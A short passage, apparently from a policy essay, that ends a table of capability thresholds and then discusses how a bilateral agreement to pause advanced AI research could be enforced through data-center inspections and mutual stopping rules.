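| 50% | 3 months | 76% |
| 75% | 1 month | Already at superhuman research |

The leader would usually reach the threshold first, just as its advantage was growing fastest, so it would have a strong reason to ignore the agreement. Inspectors would need to be in its data centers already, with a way to stop the work. If both countries had to stop when either crossed the threshold, the leader would at least know that its rival could not use the pause to catch up. An early threshold would make the agreement easier to enforce, but governments would have to act on weaker evidence, and some pauses might prove unnecessary.
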